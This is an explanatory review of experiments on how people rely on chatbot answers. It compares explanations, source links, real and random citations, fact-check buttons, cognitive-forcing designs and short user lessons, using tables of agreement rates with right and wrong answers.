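Links to sources let readers check a chatbot's answer, whereas an explanation gives them more of the chatbot's own prose. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They asked 308 Americans eight difficult questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. As in the companion study, each question came with a reply from a fictitious model called Theta, and half of the replies were wrong. Replies included an explanation, three links, both or neither.

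| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Own final answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | 45% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 48% |
| Links | 73% | 68% | 53% |
| Explanation and links | 80% | 77% | 52% |

People agreed with wrong answers more than right ones in the top row because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. The changes from that row are therefore more informative than the percentages themselves.

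Explanations fail the test because they made people agree more with wrong answers as well as right ones. They could still be useful with an accurate chatbot. If the effects were the same for a chatbot that is right nine times out of ten, explanations would lead people to accept about 10 more right answers and 0.5 more wrong ones per 100 answers. Someone who wants people to use an accurate chatbot may therefore reasonably keep the explanations, even though they don't help people find its errors.

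Links lowered people's agreement with wrong answers by 10 percentage points and, if anything, raised their agreement with right ones. When Theta gave no explanation, links added only about 30 seconds to the time people spent on a question if Theta's answer was wrong, and about 11 seconds if it was right.

But 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened at least one got 37% of the questions right and gave Theta's wrong answer to the other 63%. The share of right answers was 24% when people ignored the links and 20% when there were none. People who opened links may already have been more careful, so the links may explain only part of the difference.

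People may check even less outside an experiment. In a preliminary study, Kim and colleagues had 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT. These people opened links at a rate of 64%, compared with 26% for the online participants, possibly because they knew a researcher was listening and wanted to look diligent.

A third feature, visible contradictions, arose by accident when three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it also gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would put about half of them there. People agreed with the wrong answer 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it was consistent. Because only three explanations were contradictory, the particular questions may account for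 some of the gap.

Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find contradictions and highlight them. Whether this would help users tell right answers from wrong ones depends on how often right answers also contain contradictions. None of the 12 explanations for right answers contained one, so contradictions seem to be a valid sign of a wrong answer. In the companion study, however, self-contradictory replies were right as often as the others, so highlighting the contradictions would have lowered trust in right and wrong answers alike.

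### Citations nobody opens

The links in that experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Language models also invent references, as ChatGPT-5.2 did when asked about rosacea. If people trust an answer because it has references, without opening them, an invented reference should raise their trust about as much as a real one.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested this by having 303 participants each type ten questions of their own into a website that returned answers from ChatGPT. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw citations from a web search on the answer, while others saw citations from a previous participant's question, so an answer about the moon might cite a page about cooking.

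People trusted answers more when the answers had citations, even random ones, though random citations raised trust less than valid ones did. Five citations raised trust no more than one.

Participants could only have noticed the problem by checking the citations. Each citation was a small number in brackets, and its web address appeared when the participant moved the mouse over it. Participants did this for 193 of 1,976 answers, or about 10%. But 42% of those who saw citations checked at least one during the session, and finding one irrelevant page may have made them doubt the remaining answers.

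A larger experiment, Li and Aral's *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), apparently found the same. According to the blog post *Just Checking* (2025), they found that references raise trust in AI answers even when the references are wrong or invented.

Readers can check a reference, unlike a confident tone, by opening the page and looking for the claim. References could help even people who never open them if the developer's software made this check first and removed any that didn't support the answer. An answer with no references left would then deserve more suspicion.

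Real references can also discourage checking. Knor and colleagues found that people were less likely to verify an answer that cited highly credible sources. This is reasonable if the chatbot reports its sources correctly, but European broadcasters found many sourcing problems in chatbots' answers about the news, and a chatbot can misreport an article even when it comes from a good newspaper.

### A button that checks the facts

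Opening a source and finding the right sentence takes effort, so a developer could add a button that does it for the user. Liao and Sundar (2026), in *Chat but Verify*, tested such a button in the Penn State experiment on conversational style. They told the participants, 477 American adults, that the study was testing a new AI health assistant. Each participant picked a question from a list and received false information in reply, including the claim that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy.

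Век's *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), a Russian news article, describes the design in more detail. The assistant was called Aida, and everyone received the same scripted conversation. In the chatty version, Aida greeted people, made small talk, remembered details from earlier in the chat and displayed its replies letter by letter. The plain version did none of this. The false claims stayed on the screen for about eight seconds.

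The researchers combined each style with four arrangements for checking:

- **No check.** Participants had no way to verify the information.
- **A cue only.** Participants saw a sign that the information might need checking but couldn't act on it. McVerry describes it as a small warning icon, and Век as a button that didn't work.
- **A required check.** Participants had to click a button to continue.
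- **An optional check.** Participants could click the button or skip it.

The chatty style raised trust, but not by making Aida seem more accurate or objective. The cue alone hardly changed trust, which fell only among people who clicked the button. They also found the false information much less credible. Of the 122 people who could choose whether to click, 61 did.

Sceptical people may be more likely to click, so lower trust among those who click doesn't show that clicking made them more sceptical. In an invented example, half of the participants are doubters who would rate Aida's trustworthiness at 3 out of 7, and half are believers who would rate it at 5. Only the doubters click, and the check doesn't change their ratings. The clickers then average 3 and the others 5, so the button seems to have lowered trust by two points when it had no effect.

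Other studies suggest that people check more when they have doubts. Knor and colleagues' participants were more likely to verify answers they already doubted, and Ding and colleagues found that people who checked a citation trusted the answer less. In the quiz with warm and neutral chatbots, whether people checked depended mostly on their existing attitudes.

Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing everyone who had the optional button, including those who ignored it, with everyone who had no button. In the invented example, both groups would average 4, correctly showing that the button had no effect. The required check is even more informative, because people were assigned to that group at random and both doubters and believers had to click. McVerry says that trust fell among those who clicked but doesn't give separate figures for those who were required to click.

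The check probably has some effect, since people who learn that a claim has no support usually have good reason to drop it. But if mostly doubters click, an optional button mainly reaches the people least likely to be misled. A required button reaches everyone, but it makes them click on every answer, including trivial ones for which a check takes more effort than it saves.

Liao and Sundar tested only false information, so their experiment can't show how the button affects trust in correct answers. A reliable fact-check should raise that trust. An unreliable one could reject some correct answers, or approve a false claim and make people surer of it. Half of the participants clicked the button, which is probably more than a developer could expect after the novelty wears off, given that Ding and colleagues' participants checked only a tenth of the answers that had citations.

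### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing makes users think a question through before they can accept an answer, whereas a fact-check does some of that work for them. An interface might prompt users for their own answer first, delay the AI's advice or withhold its recommendation. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos reported that such designs can reduce overreliance on AI advice. Ibrahim and colleagues also cite that study as finding that people who don't enjoy effortful thinking are more likely to overrely.

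The AI systems in earlier studies of reliance mostly gave a single label or prediction. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three remedies on a language model's advice. They recruited 400 Americans, who answered two logic questions from the LSAT and estimated how many chickpeas or jelly beans were in two jars. Everyone answered first, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. About a quarter saw ordinary advice, and the others saw one of three versions:

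- **Disclaimer.** A fixed line told people to verify the information.
- **Highlighting.** Words to which the model had given a low probability appeared in red (below about 37%) or pink (below about 61%).
- **Implicit answer.** The advice made a case for an answer without stating it, or set out a calculation without the last step.

On the logic questions, the researchers counted how often people switched to GPT-4o's answer when it differed from their own.

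| Version of the advice | Followed good advice | Followed bad advice | Average of good advice followed and bad advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% | 55% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 64% |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 57% |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 37% | 61% |

All three versions led people to follow bad advice less often. Highlighting did so largely by making people less willing to follow any advice, since it lowered the use of good advice by 14 percentage points and of bad advice by 18. If the same drops held for advice that was right nine times out of ten, highlighting would prevent about 2 errors in every 100 disagreements but lead people to reject about 13 more pieces of good advice. The drop in the use of good advice could be due to chance, so the true drop may be smaller.

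The disclaimer was the only remedy that significantly improved the ratio of good advice followed to bad advice followed. But the result only just reached statistical significance, and the disclaimer had no such effect in the jar task. Bo and colleagues also mention alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore a warning that is usually unfounded. Participants saw this disclaimer only four times, in about ten minutes, while a regular user might see it many times a day.

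On the jars, people could accept part of the advice. The researchers measured how far they moved:

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{final estimate}-\text{first estimate}}{\text{advice}-\text{first estimate}}$$

Someone who first guesses 400, hears 800 and settles on 600 has a weight of advice of 0.5. When the researchers counted any move towards the advice as following it, people followed 91% of good ordinary advice and 85% of bad. When participants had to do the last step of the calculation themselves, the figures fell to 67% and 57%. This remedy reduced the use of good advice almost as much as the use of bad advice. Many participants may have decided that the sum wasn't worth doing.

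People also took nearly twice as long over the implicit advice on the jars as over the ordinary advice, relative to the time they spent on their own first estimate. Highlighted advice took longer than ordinary advice too, while the disclaimer added little time. People found all three versions less helpful than ordinary advice, and the highlighted version less accurate, although the underlying advice was equally good.

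None of the remedies clearly made people's final answers more accurate. Across all the groups, people got 36% of the logic questions right on their own and 46% after advice from GPT-4o. They would have got 62% right if they had always picked the better of their own answer and GPT-4o's. People who rejected bad advice were often left with a wrong answer of their own, as in Steyvers and colleagues' study.

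At least on the logic questions, participants were also more confident after choosing badly between their own answer and the advice than after choosing well, so extra effort can leave people surer of a mistake. Developers who use cognitive forcing should measure whether it improves decisions, because the time people spend is a poor guide.

These experiments may understate how much it helps to think first, because everyone in them, including those given ordinary advice, had to answer before seeing GPT-4o's answer. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that answering first is already a form of cognitive forcing. Thinking first, like payment for accuracy, probably helps more with puzzles than with facts that people can't work out for themselves.

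### Short lessons for users

A lesson takes up users' time only once, unlike a forced check on every answer. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest teaching people where chatbots fail, perhaps through games, and giving them simple summaries of what to expect from a model. Somebody who wants to know whether a chatbot can explain a tenancy agreement learns little from an 85% score on a standard test.

General lessons in AI literacy have had mixed results, but a short lesson could correct the specific mistake of believing that a language model's explanation describes how it reached its answer. In Kim and colleagues' preliminary study, nine of the 16 participants thought this was at least roughly true of ChatGPT's explanations. Several participants who knew more about language models disagreed, and one described the explanations as text that ChatGPT had learned to produce because people find it useful.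 A reader who understands this may be less impressed when a wrong answer comes with well-organized reasons.

Many users already test how reliable chatbots are, but they may not learn much from it. The University of Maryland's *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction* describes a study in which 254 people tried to expose chatbots' problems in 551 conversations. Many asked trick questions and took a good reply as proof of reliability. Trust rose whether or not people found a problem.

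A test can't be working if it raises trust whatever the result, because by Bayes' rule, if passing makes a chatbot more likely to be reliable, failing must make it less likely. People may have trusted the chatbots more because the conversations were pleasant and useful in other ways. They also tended to look for obvious faults, such as political favouritism or help with crimes, but a chatbot that refuses to explain how to build a bomb may still get a notice period wrong.

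A lesson could teach users to test a chatbot on the subject they need it for. Before relying on it for local housing rules, for example, a user could ask about a few rules that are easy to look up on the council's website, and decide in advance how many errors would be too many. This test is more relevant than a trick question about politics. It still wouldn't identify wrong answers in later conversations, so the user would need to keep checking the important answers.

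The experiment that comes closest to testing a short lesson concerns health misinformation in general. University of Oulu's *Research* describes a chatbot called Forty, which uses conversation to prepare people to resist misleading health claims, a method known as inoculation. In a study with 65 participants, talking to Forty increased their resistance more than reading about the subject or writing essays did. The result is encouraging for teaching through conversation, but resisting a false claim about vaccines is a different skill from noticing a chatbot's mistake. A lesson for chatbot users would also need to keep them willing to accept true answers.

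### The remedies compared

The figures below come from experiments that used different questions and measures, so they show what each remedy changed but not which one works best.

| Remedy | Effect on wrong answers | Effect on right answers | Effort for users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning on every answer | Slightly less belief | No clear change in belief | Almost none |
| Disclaimer on logic advice | Followed 44% instead of 56% | Followed 71% instead of 66%, possibly by chance | Little extra time, but people found the advice less helpful |
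| Explanation | Agreed with 83% instead of 78% | Agreed with 78% instead of 67% | Little extra time |
| Real, relevant links | Agreed with 68% instead of 78% | Agreed with 73% instead of 67% | About 10 to 30 seconds per question |
| Random citations | More trust in answers overall, with no separate figure for wrong ones | No separate figure | None unless people check them |
| Fact-check button | Less trust among people who click | Untested | A click, which half of people skip if they can |
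| Highlighting of doubtful words in logic advice | Followed 38% instead of 56% | Followed 52% instead of 66%, possibly by chance | More time and lower ratings |
| Implicit answer in logic advice | Followed 37% instead of 56% | Followed 58% instead of 66%, possibly by chance | Much more time |
| Short lesson | Promising for health misinformation, untested on chatbot errors | Untested | One short session |
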